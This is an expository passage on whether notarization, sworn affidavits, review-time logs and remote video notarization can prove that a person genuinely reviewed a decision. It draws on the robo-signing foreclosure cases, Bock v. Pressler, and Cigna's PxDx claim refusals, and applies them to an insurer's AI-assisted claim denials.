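The husband's German was good enough to translate for his wife, but he realised only later that the first deed named an attic flat instead of the one the couple had been shown.

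A notary who lies about an event, by contrast, can be committing a crime. The Austrian Supreme Court's collection of rulings includes a German case, OGH (1974), in which a notary did so by certifying being present at a notarization without having taken part. It would still have been a crime if an assistant had read every word correctly, because the certificate concerned the notary's presence. Austria's own rule, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 38 NO*, makes notaries answerable for everything a deed describes as happening in front of them, including accidental errors.

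In BGH (2016), a case about a wrong home address in a contract, the court held that a German deed proves that somebody made a statement, but not that the statement is correct. A German notary is a better witness than an American one to what the parties heard and approved, but neither vouches for the truth of what the parties say.

Under Swiss law, when a person making a will does not read and sign it, an official reads it aloud before two witnesses, and the person declares that it contains their wishes. According to the rule in droit-bilingue.ch's *Drawing up a will without the testator reading and signing it*, the witnesses attest to the declaration and the reading, and separately give their opinion on whether the person was mentally capable of making a will. Anyone who later disputes the will can see what the witnesses observed and what was their opinion.

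### Draft certificates for the insurer's reviewer

Suppose the insurer's employee writes a short statement: "Before I approved the refusal, I read the surgeon's notes and considered whether the customer needed the treatment." She takes it to an outside notary. For an acknowledgment, the notary could truthfully sign this:

> On 4 March, the reviewer appeared before me and showed me her passport. She declared that she had signed the attached statement for the purpose stated in it.

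Notarizing the reviewer's statement would prove very little. It would stop the insurer from inventing a reviewer, and the reviewer would find it hard to deny later that she had signed it. But she could have signed it weeks after the refusal, without opening the notes, and the notary's certificate would still be accurate.

A jurat would be somewhat better:

> On 4 March, the reviewer appeared before me and showed me her passport. She signed the attached statement in front of me and swore that it was true.

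She has now sworn to the statement, so if she knows that she never opened the notes, she is lying under oath. But the value of the jurat depends on the wording of her statement. If she swears "I read the surgeon's notes," she can remember whether she did, and an investigator can check the software's log. She could much more easily swear "I considered whether the customer needed the treatment" and mean it after a quick glance.

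The notary could instead watch the decision itself. The model law defines an electronic signature broadly enough to include a click, provided that the person intends it as a signature. If the employee's click meets that test, the notary could witness it:

> On 4 March at 10:19, I watched the reviewer click "approve" on the refusal of this claim. I had identified her from her passport.

This certificate fixes the time of the decision and rules out the possibility that a colleague or a script clicked for her. It contains nothing about what she did before 10:19. For that, the insurer might offer its log, and the notary could certify a printout:

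> I compared the attached printout with the insurer's electronic log for this claim. The printout is a complete and accurate copy.

The printout would reveal any later changes the insurer made to the log, but the notary does not know whether the log was correct in the first place.

A certificate on the German model would require the witness to take part in the review. The version below keeps the witness's opinion separate, as the Swiss rule does. It also requires the employee to explain the claim herself. German law does not require this step, but a nod would not be enough here, just as it was not enough in the Moroccan couple's case.

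> Before the refusal took effect, I read the surgeon's notes and the system's recommendation aloud to the reviewer. I explained what a refusal would mean for the customer and told her she was free to allow the claim. She explained to me what the surgeon had asked for and why the system advised against it. She then approved the refusal and signed this record in front of me. From her answers, I believe she understood the claim.

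This is by far the strongest of the five, because the employee has certainly heard the evidence and the witness has some basis for thinking that she understood it. It would also be expensive, because the witness would need to know enough about knee operations to explain the notes and recognise a wrong answer, much as a German notary needs to know property law. The witness would also have to be impartial towards a customer who is not in the room. German notaries owe impartiality to all the parties, which the Bundesnotarkammer notes is part of their oath of office, but they can normally question both sides, or their representatives, at the meeting.

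The more serious difficulty is that reviewing a decision requires something different from signing a contract. A house sale can go ahead if the buyer understands the contract and wants to sign it, even if the price is foolish. The German procedure is designed to establish that understanding and willingness. The insurer's employee must also be ready to reject the recommendation. If she listened to every word, explained the claim correctly and then approved the refusal because she always follows the system, every sentence in the witness's certificate would still be true.

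## Swearing to facts nobody checked: the robo-signing cases

If the insurer's employee swore before a notary that she had read the surgeon's notes, her oath would be worth something only if she had read them. In the years up to 2010, American mortgage companies relied on the same kind of oath to repossess people's homes. Their employees signed huge numbers of affidavits, or written statements sworn to be true, without checking most of what they swore to, a practice that became known as robo-signing. *Robo Signers* (Liddell and Liddell, 2013) reports that one federal court defined it as completing foreclosure documents "without personal knowledge of the documents' veracity" and without verifying the contents.

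Personal knowledge is knowledge of facts from one's own perception or examination. Someone who only heard that a fence fell does not have personal knowledge of it. In Maine, where the best-documented case took place, court rules required affidavits of this kind to be based on personal knowledge and to show that the affiant, the person swearing, was competent to testify about the facts.

### From the loan file to the judge

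A lender forecloses when it takes and sells a home because the borrower has stopped paying. In 23 states, lenders usually foreclosed through summary judgment, in which a judge decides the case without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. In *Foreclosed Justice*, his written testimony to Congress, Cox (2010) explained that an affidavit replaces a live witness in these cases. The person who signs it normally works for the servicer, the company that collects payments for the loan's owner. Cox, a retired bank lawyer who had begun defending Maine homeowners without pay, estimated that fewer than 6% of those who needed a lawyer could get one, so hardly anybody questioned the affidavits.

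The judge therefore depended on a chain of people. The right-hand column shows what happened at GMAC Mortgage, then the fifth-largest servicer in the country.

| Link | What should happen | What happened at GMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Loan file | The servicer records payments and notices accurately | Other departments entered the data, and the affiant did not know how they checked it |
| Affiant's check | An employee compares the affidavit with the file | He compared the sums and the borrower's name with a computer screen |
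| Oath | The employee swears to a notary that the affidavit is true | He signed and handed it back to his staff |
| Notary | The notary identifies the employee and takes the oath | The notary certified an appearance and an oath that had not taken place |
| Court | The judge relies on the affidavit as testimony | The judge ruled against the borrower on everything except the amount she owed |

### What Jeffrey Stephan checked

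Nicolle Bradbury took out a $75,000 mortgage in 2003 on a house in Denmark, Maine. GMAC serviced the loan for Fannie Mae, a government-controlled mortgage company. In August 2009 Jeffrey Stephan, a GMAC "limited signing officer" in Pennsylvania, signed an affidavit stating that she was in default. He claimed in the affidavit that he had custody and control of the loan records and personal knowledge of them.

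Cox, who represented Bradbury, questioned Stephan under oath in a pretrial deposition in June 2010. Stephan estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and accepted that he might have signed about 10,000 the previous December. Outside lawyers drafted the affidavits with the signer's name left blank, and Stephan's staff stamped it in. Stephan did not read every paragraph or look at the attached copies of loan documents, although he swore that the copies were true and correct.

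Stephan testified that for every affidavit he did compare the principal, interest, late charges and escrow (money held for taxes and insurance) with GMAC's computer system. But he had never worked in the department that handled payments and did not know how its data entered the system. If a clerk had recorded a payment wrongly, the same error could appear in both the affidavit and the system, and his comparison would not catch it.

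He also agreed that he relied on the outside lawyers to make sure the documents were accurate. But the lawyers presented his oath to the court as the evidence that the facts were true, so each side could treat the other as the one who had checked.

Stephan said his pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, and that he was following GMAC's procedures. Cox blames costs, arguing that it was cheaper to pay one person a low wage to sign than to train enough employees who knew the loans. Servicers also paid their lawyers a flat fee per case and gave bonuses to the fastest. Cox was an opponent of GMAC, but the company's record supports him on one point, that it knew about the problem.

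In May 2006 a Florida court found that GMAC had submitted false testimony through another signing officer, Margie Kwiatanowski. GMAC's legal staff then circulated a directive telling signers to read and understand every document and to sign only in front of the notary, but Stephan's department did the opposite for years. By 2008 Kwiatanowski was running the document signing department and supervising Stephan.

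### Knowledge at second hand

Other signers gave similar accounts in depositions that ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, collected in 2010. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase testified that she had no personal knowledge about the documents, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". She signed statements that a lender had the right to foreclose, but she did not know whether it did.

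Her answer makes some sense, because managers in any large organisation depend on their staff. Cottrell could honestly have sworn that she supervised people who checked the files, provided she had made sure they did. A judge could then have asked to hear from one of them. Instead, she swore that she knew the facts herself, which hid the staff's role from the judge.

Relying on others to check facts is also risky if nobody confirms that they did. Stephan testified that his staff did not verify the information before he signed. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent no more than 30 seconds on each document, did not read them all, and relied on an outside contractor, Lender Processing Services, to vet the contents.

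Stanley Silva signed default notices in Nevada, where a lender can foreclose without going to court. His employer was signing for a second company, which was the agent of a third, which was the agent of Wells Fargo. When a lawyer asked which documents he reviewed before signing, he answered, "We don't review any documents." According to ProPublica, he also agreed that his signature did not mean anything in the notice was true.

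### Notaries in the same office

Stephan's affidavit ended with a jurat, but he had neither appeared before the notary nor sworn to anything. About six notaries worked in his department, and his staff took the signed affidavits to them. Kwiatanowski had left hers in a folder for a notary elsewhere in the building, who usually signed them later that day.

Bryan Bly, who worked for Nationwide Title Clearing in Florida, signed as many as 5,000 mortgage assignments a day. These documents transfer a mortgage from one owner to another. According to *Mortgage mess redux*, a Reuters investigation (Paltrow, 2011), Bly testified that the company's notaries received stacks of signed papers and falsely certified that he had signed in front of them. He also testified that he did not understand key words in the documents.

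Some law firms appear to have been worse. Kelly Scott, a former legal assistant at the Law Offices of David J. Stern in Florida, testified that paralegals acting as notaries often notarized documents before anyone had signed them. The firm's lawyer denied any misconduct. According to the National Notary Association's *Foreclosure Misconduct Claims Send Cold Reminders*, Tammie Lou Kapusta, a former employee of a Florida law firm under investigation, alleged that notaries stamped stacks of blank documents and that anyone in the office could use their stamps.

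Even a notary who followed the rules would not have discovered that Stephan had skipped most of the affidavit. But Stephan was signing about 400 documents a day, and if he had been required to appear and swear to each affidavit among them, GMAC would probably have had to use more signers or produce fewer affidavits. Each oath would also have reminded him what he was claiming.

The notaries had little reason to insist on accurate certificates, because they worked for the company that needed them. American notarial law generally allows this kind of employment. In these cases, the false certificates came to light because opposing lawyers and investigators questioned the people involved. There is no sign that any notary reported the problem.

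In 2010 Congress nearly made bulk notarization easier. It passed a bill requiring courts to accept notarizations from other states, and critics said the bill would cover certificates that computers stamped in bulk. President Obama refused to sign it.

### Forged signatures at DocX

Stephan signed his own name, but employees at DocX, a subsidiary of Lender Processing Services, forged signatures. The company's president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty in 2012 to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years* reports more than a million documents with forged or false signatures and fraudulent notarizations over six years. Johnson-Seck had trusted the group that owned DocX to vet her documents.

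The offence carried a maximum prison term of five years, the U.S. Department of Justice announced when Brown pleaded guilty. She also received a 40-month sentence in Michigan for racketeering and a $15,000 fine, according to National Mortgage News' *Former DocX President Sentenced in Florida for Robo-Signing Scam*.

An identity check would stop this kind of forgery, but it would not have stopped Stephan, who was the person named on his affidavits. A fingerprint login would likewise identify the insurer's employee without showing whether the employee had reviewed the decision.

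A weaker login might not even prove who signed. Lawrence Buckley, who managed a Texas law firm, testified in 2011 that he let other lawyers there put his electronic signature on sworn court documents he had never seen, a practice his own lawyer saw nothing wrong with.

### Sanctions and settlements

The judge in Bradbury's case found that GMAC had submitted Stephan's affidavit in bad faith and ordered Fannie Mae to pay her legal costs for exposing it. He declined to consider whether the companies were also in contempt of court. Maine's top court upheld that decision in 2011, according to Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*.

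In spring 2011, 14 servicers agreed with federal bank regulators to stop filing false documents and to compensate some of the people they had harmed. They neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, and the regulators let them oversee their own internal investigations. By July, Paltrow had found that at least five of the 14 were still filing documents of questionable validity. The companies denied having filed any false documents since the previous autumn. Bly signed thousands more assignments that year before his employer moved him to another job.

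In February 2012, government authorities reached a larger settlement with five companies: Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Ally Financial, GMAC's parent. Liddell and Liddell give estimates of its value from $26 billion to $39 billion. The settlement did not cover criminal liability or loans owned by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which together owned more than half of American mortgages.

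New York's courts had already tried a different remedy. From October 2010 they required the lender's lawyer to affirm personally that the foreclosure papers were accurate. Liddell and Liddell cite a report in the *New York Law Journal* that foreclosures fell sharply as lawyers adjusted to the rule. Some lawyers may have doubted their clients' papers, while others may have needed time to check them.

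### Were the borrowers in default anyway?

The mortgage companies argued that the mistakes had harmed nobody. "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house," said Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. In another Maine case, GMAC's lawyers called the faults in a Stephan affidavit "procedural defects". They pointed out that the borrower, Gordon James, admitted missing payments, and they submitted a new declaration confirming the important facts.

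Most borrowers facing foreclosure probably were behind on their payments. Even Paltrow, whose investigation was highly critical of the banks, accepts this about the vast majority. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators published a review of about 2,800 foreclosure files from the 14 servicers, and found that the borrowers in them were seriously delinquent. However, the examiners did not analyse each loan's full payment history, so they could have missed a borrower who had paid on time but whose servicer had recorded the payments wrongly.

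Something like this happened to Michael and Pamella Negrea in Ohio. Cox's testimony includes a newspaper report that their lender or GMAC filed for foreclosure three times although they had never missed a payment. GMAC had applied their money to penalties it had agreed to cancel. The couple won more than $217,000, but the third case began anyway. Nobody knows how many similar cases there were, and Cox admits he has no statistics.

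Even when a borrower has defaulted, the company bringing the case must have the right to foreclose. JPMorgan Chase conceded in a New York bankruptcy case that it had never owned a loan it claimed to have transferred. *Maine Supreme Court denies foreclosure when the lender filed fraudulent affidavits* (Singer, 2011) describes a case brought by HSBC in which an affiant swore that a mortgage transfer was on the public record when nobody had recorded it yet. Levy's dissent from the top court's ruling in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* noted that Stephan's affidavit left out an agreement that had changed the terms of Bradbury's loan.

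The industry's defence would be weak even if every borrower had been in default. The affidavit is supposed to establish whether a particular borrower has missed payments; the judge already knows that most people facing foreclosure have. Stephan's method would have produced the same affidavit for the Negreas as for somebody who had not paid in a year. The courts had relied on a check of each case that never happened, and they could not tell from the papers that it hadn't. Levy wrote that a careless or dishonest affiant "encounters few barriers" to producing an affidavit that looks trustworthy.

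The same reply applies to an insurer whose AI system is right about 97 claims in every 100. The system's accuracy does not excuse telling a customer that a person reviewed her claim when nobody did, though the insurer might reasonably argue that such a system needs less human review.

### What an affiant can take from others

Personal knowledge cannot mean that the affiant saw everything happen. Nobody at GMAC watched Bradbury fail to pay, and the clerks who recorded her earlier payments may have left the company. American courts deal with this through the business-records rule, an exception to the general ban on second-hand evidence. Under the federal version, a court can accept a company's record if:

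- somebody with knowledge of the event made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time
- the company kept the record in the course of its regular activity
- making such records was its regular practice

A records custodian or another qualified witness normally has to show that all this is true, in court or in a signed certificate. The other side can still object that the source or method is untrustworthy.

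Under this rule, the affiant can rely on the clerk's record of a payment, but must know how the company makes and keeps its records and must have looked at the ones in question. The 2012 settlement similarly allowed affiants to gain personal knowledge by reviewing the servicer's books and records.

GMAC's lawyers relied on this idea in the James case, arguing that Stephan's affidavit rested on his knowledge of business records and not of the events. This would have been a good answer if he'd had that knowledge. His affidavit in Bradbury's case repeated the rule's conditions almost word for word, but he told Cox that he did not know how staff entered payments, how GMAC ensured the data was accurate, or how it protected the system. He had not looked at the loan documents either.

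Cottrell's staff could have solved her problem by swearing to the facts they had checked themselves. Chase would then have needed more people willing to swear, and a borrower's lawyer could have questioned the person who had seen the file.

### Reading only the AI's summary

The surgeon who examined the customer's knee wrote notes at the time, as a normal part of the job. The insurer's employee, who never examined the knee, can rely on those notes much as a bank's affiant relies on a payment record. But suppose the insurer's AI system condenses the 40-page file into one paragraph, and she reads only that.

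The summary is a different kind of document from the surgeon's notes, because the system that wrote it never saw the patient and wrote it for the decision that the employee is supposed to be checking. The closest parallel in the foreclosure cases is what Kwiatanowski read before signing her affidavits against a Florida couple, Robert and Lillian Jackson.

Kwiatanowski had sworn that she had examined the relevant loan documents and that every allegation against the Jacksons was correct. She had looked at only one computer page, which GMAC called the foreclosure work screen and which showed the total debt. She put the default at February 2004. The Jacksons' lawyer told her that they had cancelled cheques showing that GMAC had cashed payments that January and February. Elsewhere in GMAC's system, an employee had noted that one of the payments on the account might be incorrect. Kwiatanowski could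 not have learned about this dispute from the work screen, because it did not display disputes.

A summary can mislead the insurer's employee in the same way. If it leaves out the surgeon's remark that the customer still cannot climb stairs, she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. If the same system also wrote the recommendation, one misreading of the notes could affect both texts, and she would find that they agreed, just as Stephan's figures agreed with his screen.

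The insurer could reduce this risk by having people compare a sample of summaries with the full files. If the summaries rarely left out anything important, the employee would have more reason to trust the system than Stephan had to trust GMAC's data. But good results on the sample would not show whether the summary of this customer's claim was complete. A party in an American court that uses a summary to prove what long records contain must let the other side examine the originals, whereas the insurer's customer may never learn that there was a summary.

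The employee could truthfully swear, "I read the system's summary of this claim and approved the refusal on that basis." The customer would then at least know to ask about the surgeon's notes. But the employee could not truthfully swear that she had reviewed the file, and under Colorado's definition she would not have considered the primary evidence.

If a nurse had read the notes and briefed her, the nurse could sign a statement about what the notes contained and answer questions about it under oath. An AI system cannot do that, so the insurer can claim that a person considered the surgeon's notes only if a person has read them.

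## What review time can prove

Software usually records when an employee opens and closes a file, so the length of a review is one of the few things about it that an outsider can measure. The insurer's employee who opened the physiotherapy claim at 10:14 and clicked at 10:19 had five minutes to consider it. An American court has ruled on a review that lasted four seconds.

### Four seconds for Daniel Bock

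HSBC sold Daniel Bock's unpaid credit card debt, which ended up with Midland Funding, a debt buyer. Midland hired Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey debt-collection law firm, which sued Bock in October 2011 for $8,021.57 plus interest. Ralph Gulko, a lawyer at the firm, signed the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Bock settled for $3,000 but also sued the firm in federal court, arguing that Gulko signed too many complaints to have read them.

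The federal judge, McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, described the firm's process:

1. Midland sent Bock's details electronically, and staff who were not lawyers checked that nothing was missing.
2. Software checked whether he had died, gone bankrupt or hired a lawyer.
3. The firm sent him a letter demanding payment and waited 35 days.
4. Two more teams without lawyers checked details such as his address and the time limit for suing, and the second team filled in a standard complaint.
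5. The complaint joined an electronic queue for Gulko.

Gulko had the complaint on one screen and a summary of Midland's data on another. If they matched and he saw no warnings, he typed "GD", for "good", and the software added his signature. The firm's computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds. Gulko went through 673 complaints that day and rejected ten. He usually went through 300 to 400 a day, though on some days he reached 1,000.

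The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors to mislead people. Courts had already held that a lawyer's name on a collection letter implies that the lawyer has considered the case. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson*, for example, a lawyer glanced at each account for a few seconds, which an appeals court dismissed as clerical work. McNulty applied the same principle to complaints. A signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it.

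McNulty did not set a minimum review time. The judge wrote that reasonable people could disagree about how much review is enough, but "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it".

There was other evidence besides the four seconds. Nobody at the firm had read Bock's card agreement or the contract that transferred his debt to Midland, although the complaint began by stating that Midland owned the account. McNulty added that the four seconds might have counted for less if Gulko had learned the contents of those documents in some other way. A lawyer who studies a file on Monday can reasonably sign the complaint in four seconds on Tuesday. But the firm did not dispute that no lawyer had worked on Bock's case before Gulko opened the file.

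### The firm's defence

Pressler argued that its lawyers had designed a thorough process and that the earlier checks let Gulko work quickly. It said that consumer debt cases are simple and nearly identical, and it called its standardised method its "secret sauce". It also pointed out that the allegations in the complaint were not false.

The defence has some merit. If software has already confirmed that a debtor is alive and lives in the right county, a lawyer gains little by checking again. Two federal agencies accepted this when they supported Bock on appeal. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Federal Trade Commission* (2015), they said a lawyer may delegate part of the review to staff or a computer program, but must still make the final judgement about whether the debt is valid.

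The agencies argued that nobody had made that judgement. The firm's checks could find missing details and reasons not to sue, but no step tested whether Midland's figures were right. The data had changed hands three times on its way from HSBC to Pressler, and each transfer could have introduced errors. Gulko then compared the complaint with the same data his colleagues had used to write it, much as Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC compared affidavits with a computer screen. The agencies did not say how long a proper review takes, because four seconds was too short under "any conceivable standard".

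At the appeal hearing, Pressler's lawyer warned that under Bock's theory "every lawyer is subject to being second-guessed", according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Mulls Over Definition of Meaningful Attorney Involvement*. A Maryland appeals court had recently declined to adopt the "meaningful attorney involvement" standard, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB files amicus brief in FDCPA case applying meaningful attorney involvement standard* (2015). The warning would be more persuasive if Gulko had spent five minutes on the file, because the court would then have had to decide how fast a competent lawyer can work.

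### A right to the truth about review

The appeals court never decided whether four seconds was enough. While the case was on appeal, the Supreme Court ruled in *Spokeo v. Robins* that nobody can sue in federal court over a procedural violation that did them no concrete harm. Writing for the appeals court in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, Rendell (2016) sent the case back to McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered concrete harm.

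Pressler argued that Bock had not been harmed, because he did not deny owing the money and any poor legal work hurt only the client who had paid for it. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, disagreed and restored the judgment for $1,000, the most the law allows without proof of financial loss.

McNulty explained that the law did not entitle Bock to have a lawyer review his case, but it did entitle him to the truth about whether one had. People who believe a lawyer has examined the claim against them may accept a bad settlement because they think the claim must be sound. Similarly, the insurer's customer may decide not to appeal if she wrongly believes that someone read her surgeon's notes and disagreed with them.

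The ruling concerns debt collectors, so it does not bind an insurer that uses AI, but it did matter to the collection industry. insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff* reports that collection lawyers had already changed their practices by 2017, after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau settled with Pressler and another firm in separate matters.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

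Cigna's doctors may have spent even less time on each decision than Gulko did. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's use of PxDx, the system at issue in the customers' lawsuit. PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis, and marked the claim for refusal if it did not match. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One of the doctors said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

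Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused about 121,000 of them.

Dopke had also signed a letter to Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, refusing to pay $350 for a blood test on the grounds that it was not medically necessary. The test had found the vitamin D deficiency that van Terheyden's own doctor suspected. Van Terheyden appealed twice, and an independent reviewer eventually decided that the test was justified. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

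Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could use it to reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews do not deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PxDx, contradicted the company, saying the claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

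Judge Dale Drozd let part of the customers' lawsuit against Cigna continue in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). According to Courthouse News, he found that a process in which a medical director merely "pushes the button" would conflict with the wording of the insurance plan. He did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had actually worked this way, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true.

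Drozd also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six customers could not sue over PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna had submitted an affidavit from one of its doctors to support the argument.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*. The two remaining customers planned to ask the judge by 29 October to let them sue on behalf of others. The judge had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. No court has ruled on whether the 1.2-second figure is right.

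### Laws that require a doctor's review

ProPublica reported that many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refused it on medical grounds. Newer laws are more specific. Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025 and in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and only after considering the patient's own history and circumstances.

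A doctor who signs 50 refusals with one click is clearly not reviewing them individually, and the times in a log would show this. The log would be less useful against a doctor who opened each claim for a minute and then agreed with the software. Neither law sets a minimum time.

### The ceiling calculation

Customers and journalists rarely see a log like Pressler's, but they can sometimes find out how many cases a reviewer handled. That is enough to work out the longest average time the reviewer could have spent on each one:

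ceiling = working seconds ÷ number of cases

A month of 22 eight-hour days has 176 working hours, or 633,600 seconds. Stephan signed 6,000 to 10,000 documents a month, which left at most 106 seconds for each in a quiet month and 63 in the busiest. The table applies the same assumptions to Gulko and to three Cigna medical directors.

| Signer | Caseload | Longest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan, quiet month | 6,000 in a month | 106 seconds |
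| Stephan, busiest month | 10,000 in a month | 63 seconds |
| Gulko, the day he approved Bock's complaint | 673 in a day | 43 seconds |
| Gulko, busiest days | 1,000 in a day | 29 seconds |
| Paul Rossi, Cigna | 63,000 in two months | 20 seconds |
| Richard Capek, Cigna | 80,000 in two months | 16 seconds |
| Cheryl Dopke, Cigna | 121,000 in two months | 10 seconds |

The true average is usually much lower, because the calculation doesn't subtract time for breaks or other work. At 1.2 seconds each, Dopke's refusals would have taken about 40 hours, or one working week out of two months. Working sixteen-hour days without a day off would have raised the maximum to only 28 seconds per claim.

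The ceiling limits only the average time per case. If Gulko had given four seconds to each of the 663 complaints he approved, he could have spent more than seven hours on the ten he rejected. There is no sign that he did, but an insurer might reasonably say that its employee moves quickly through easy claims to concentrate on difficult ones. An inspector should then ask which claims the employee treats as easy, because she may be saving time on the ones she rejects, as the hiring manager in the ICO's case study did with candidates.

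The time a file was open disproves a review only if the review must have taken longer. The surgeon's notes and other papers in the physiotherapy claim run to 40 pages. At 300 words a page and an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, they would take 50 minutes to read. The employee had the file open for five minutes, so she could not truthfully swear that she had read all of it that morning, though she might truthfully swear to having read the surgeon's two-page conclusion.

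### Why a long review proves little

If the employee's log showed 50 minutes instead of five, she might have read every page, or she might have opened the file and left her desk. Software that tracks scrolling could rule out that she left, but not that she scrolled without reading. Even if she read carefully, automation bias could still have affected her decision.

A short review time can also mislead. The employee might have read the notes on paper, or studied the claim the day before and returned only to approve the refusal. An inspector should add up all the time the employee spent on the claim and ask what else she knew about it, as McNulty did with Gulko. The insurer should have to produce evidence of any earlier work, since it is the one claiming the work was done.

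### Minimum times and padding

Lawmakers could require a reviewer to spend at least five minutes on each refusal. This would end batch signing, and an employer could no longer expect one person to handle 400 refusals a day, which would take more than 33 hours. But reviewers who don't want to read the files could wait out the five minutes, so the logged time would be weaker evidence that they had read them.

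Suppose 50 of 100 reviews are careful, and all 50 last more than five minutes. The other 50 are careless, but ten of them also last that long because a phone call interrupts the reviewer. A long review is then careful in 50 cases out of 60, or 83% of the time. Once a rule requires reviews to last more than five minutes, the careless reviewers wait that long too. All 100 reviews then pass, but only half are careful.

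An employer could even pad review times automatically by disabling the "approve" button for the first five minutes. An employee might then open ten files at once, wait five minutes, and approve them all, and the log would show 50 minutes of review. If the log is genuine, an inspector can catch this by checking whether her review times overlap or add up to more than her working day.

The pattern of review times can also reveal padding. Careful reviewers generally take longer over a 90-page file than a three-page one. If nearly all of an employee's reviews end a few seconds after the five-minute mark, regardless of file length, she is probably waiting for five minutes to pass. However, an employee who knows about this check could vary her waiting times.

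A minimum review time can also harm careful reviewers. A five-minute minimum wastes their time on a claim they can settle in one minute, such as a duplicate, and a manager may start to treat five minutes as normal for a claim that needs 30.

A limit on the number of cases avoids some of these problems, because the reviewer can decide how to divide her time. Under US federal rules, laboratory workers who check slides for signs of cancer may examine no more than 100 a day, over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes for each. The rules also forbid laboratories to use the limit as a performance target. An insurer could set its own limit by timing careful reviewers on a sample of real claims. Its employee would then have enough time to read the surgeon's notes, but the limit would not prove that she had read them.

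## Appearing before a notary by video

A video might show whether the insurer's employee was at her desk, which a log of review times cannot do. American notaries have replaced many face-to-face meetings with live video, and their rules are a useful guide to recording an official act as it happens. This practice, known as remote online notarization, involves notarizing an electronic document over a live video link, usually with identity checks and a recording.

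### How video replaced the room

Virginia passed the first law of this kind in 2011, and its notaries could use video from July 2012. In most other states, the signer still had to be in the same room as the notary. In 2016, the Uniform Law Commission added an optional section to its model law to cover signers outside the United States. It extended this to signers anywhere in 2018 and added optional rules on paper documents and oaths in 2021. Lenders and title insurers, which insure buyers against flaws in a property's ownership, had been promoting their own model bill since 2017, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association's *Remote Online Notarization*.

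The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) counted about 22 states that had online notarization laws when the pandemic began, though some had not yet issued the regulations needed to put those laws into practice. Nearly all the other states then allowed some form of remote notarization as an emergency measure. By August 2021, 36 states had passed online notarization laws, according to DLA Piper's *Remote notarization is here to stay* (2021).

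For 2026, counts of the states that allow online notarization range from 42 to 49. *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?* (Motto, 2026), written for Proof, a company that sells online notarization, gives both figures. The count of 49 leaves out only California, whose law takes effect in 2030. The count of 42, from late 2025, includes only states whose own notaries can already notarize online, so it is the better guide to what notaries may do.

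Massachusetts and North Carolina, like California, have passed laws that are not yet in effect. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Remote Online Notarization* page tells notaries not to use online platforms yet, because the required training is not available. Motto lists Alabama, Connecticut, Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina as having no effective law. Alabama does let signers appear by video, but its notaries must sign in ink, according to Proof's *State RON Laws*. In Georgia, a legislative committee has advanced a permanent law, according to the National Notary Association's *July 2026 notary news from around the country* (2026).

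These differences matter less to signers than to notaries, because states generally accept each other's notarizations, so a signer in Mississippi can use a notary in Virginia. The main exception is Connecticut, which bars online notarization for its own real estate closings.

A federal bill, the SECURE Notarization Act, would let notaries in every state work online under minimum standards and would require states and federal courts to recognise the results. The House approved a version in February 2023 (NAHB, *House Approves Remote Notary Bill*, 2023), but it did not become law. Supporters introduced new versions in 2025. The House bill was still in committee in April 2026 (The Lobby News, *SECURE Notarization Act of 2025*), and as of June the Senate had taken no action on its bill since the day it was introduced (Congress Docket, *SECURE Notarization Act of 2025*). Both bills will lapse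 if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

### One session under the model law

Suppose a widow is selling a vacant lot 800 miles from her home. She opens a link on her laptop and meets a notary by video.

The notary must first identify her. As in an office, the notary can rely on personal knowledge or on a credible witness, who may appear by video if the notary also checks the witness's identity. Otherwise, the notary must use at least two different types of identity proofing, in which a third party checks her identity against public or private data. One type might be software that examines a photograph of her driver's license, and another a quiz about her past addresses.

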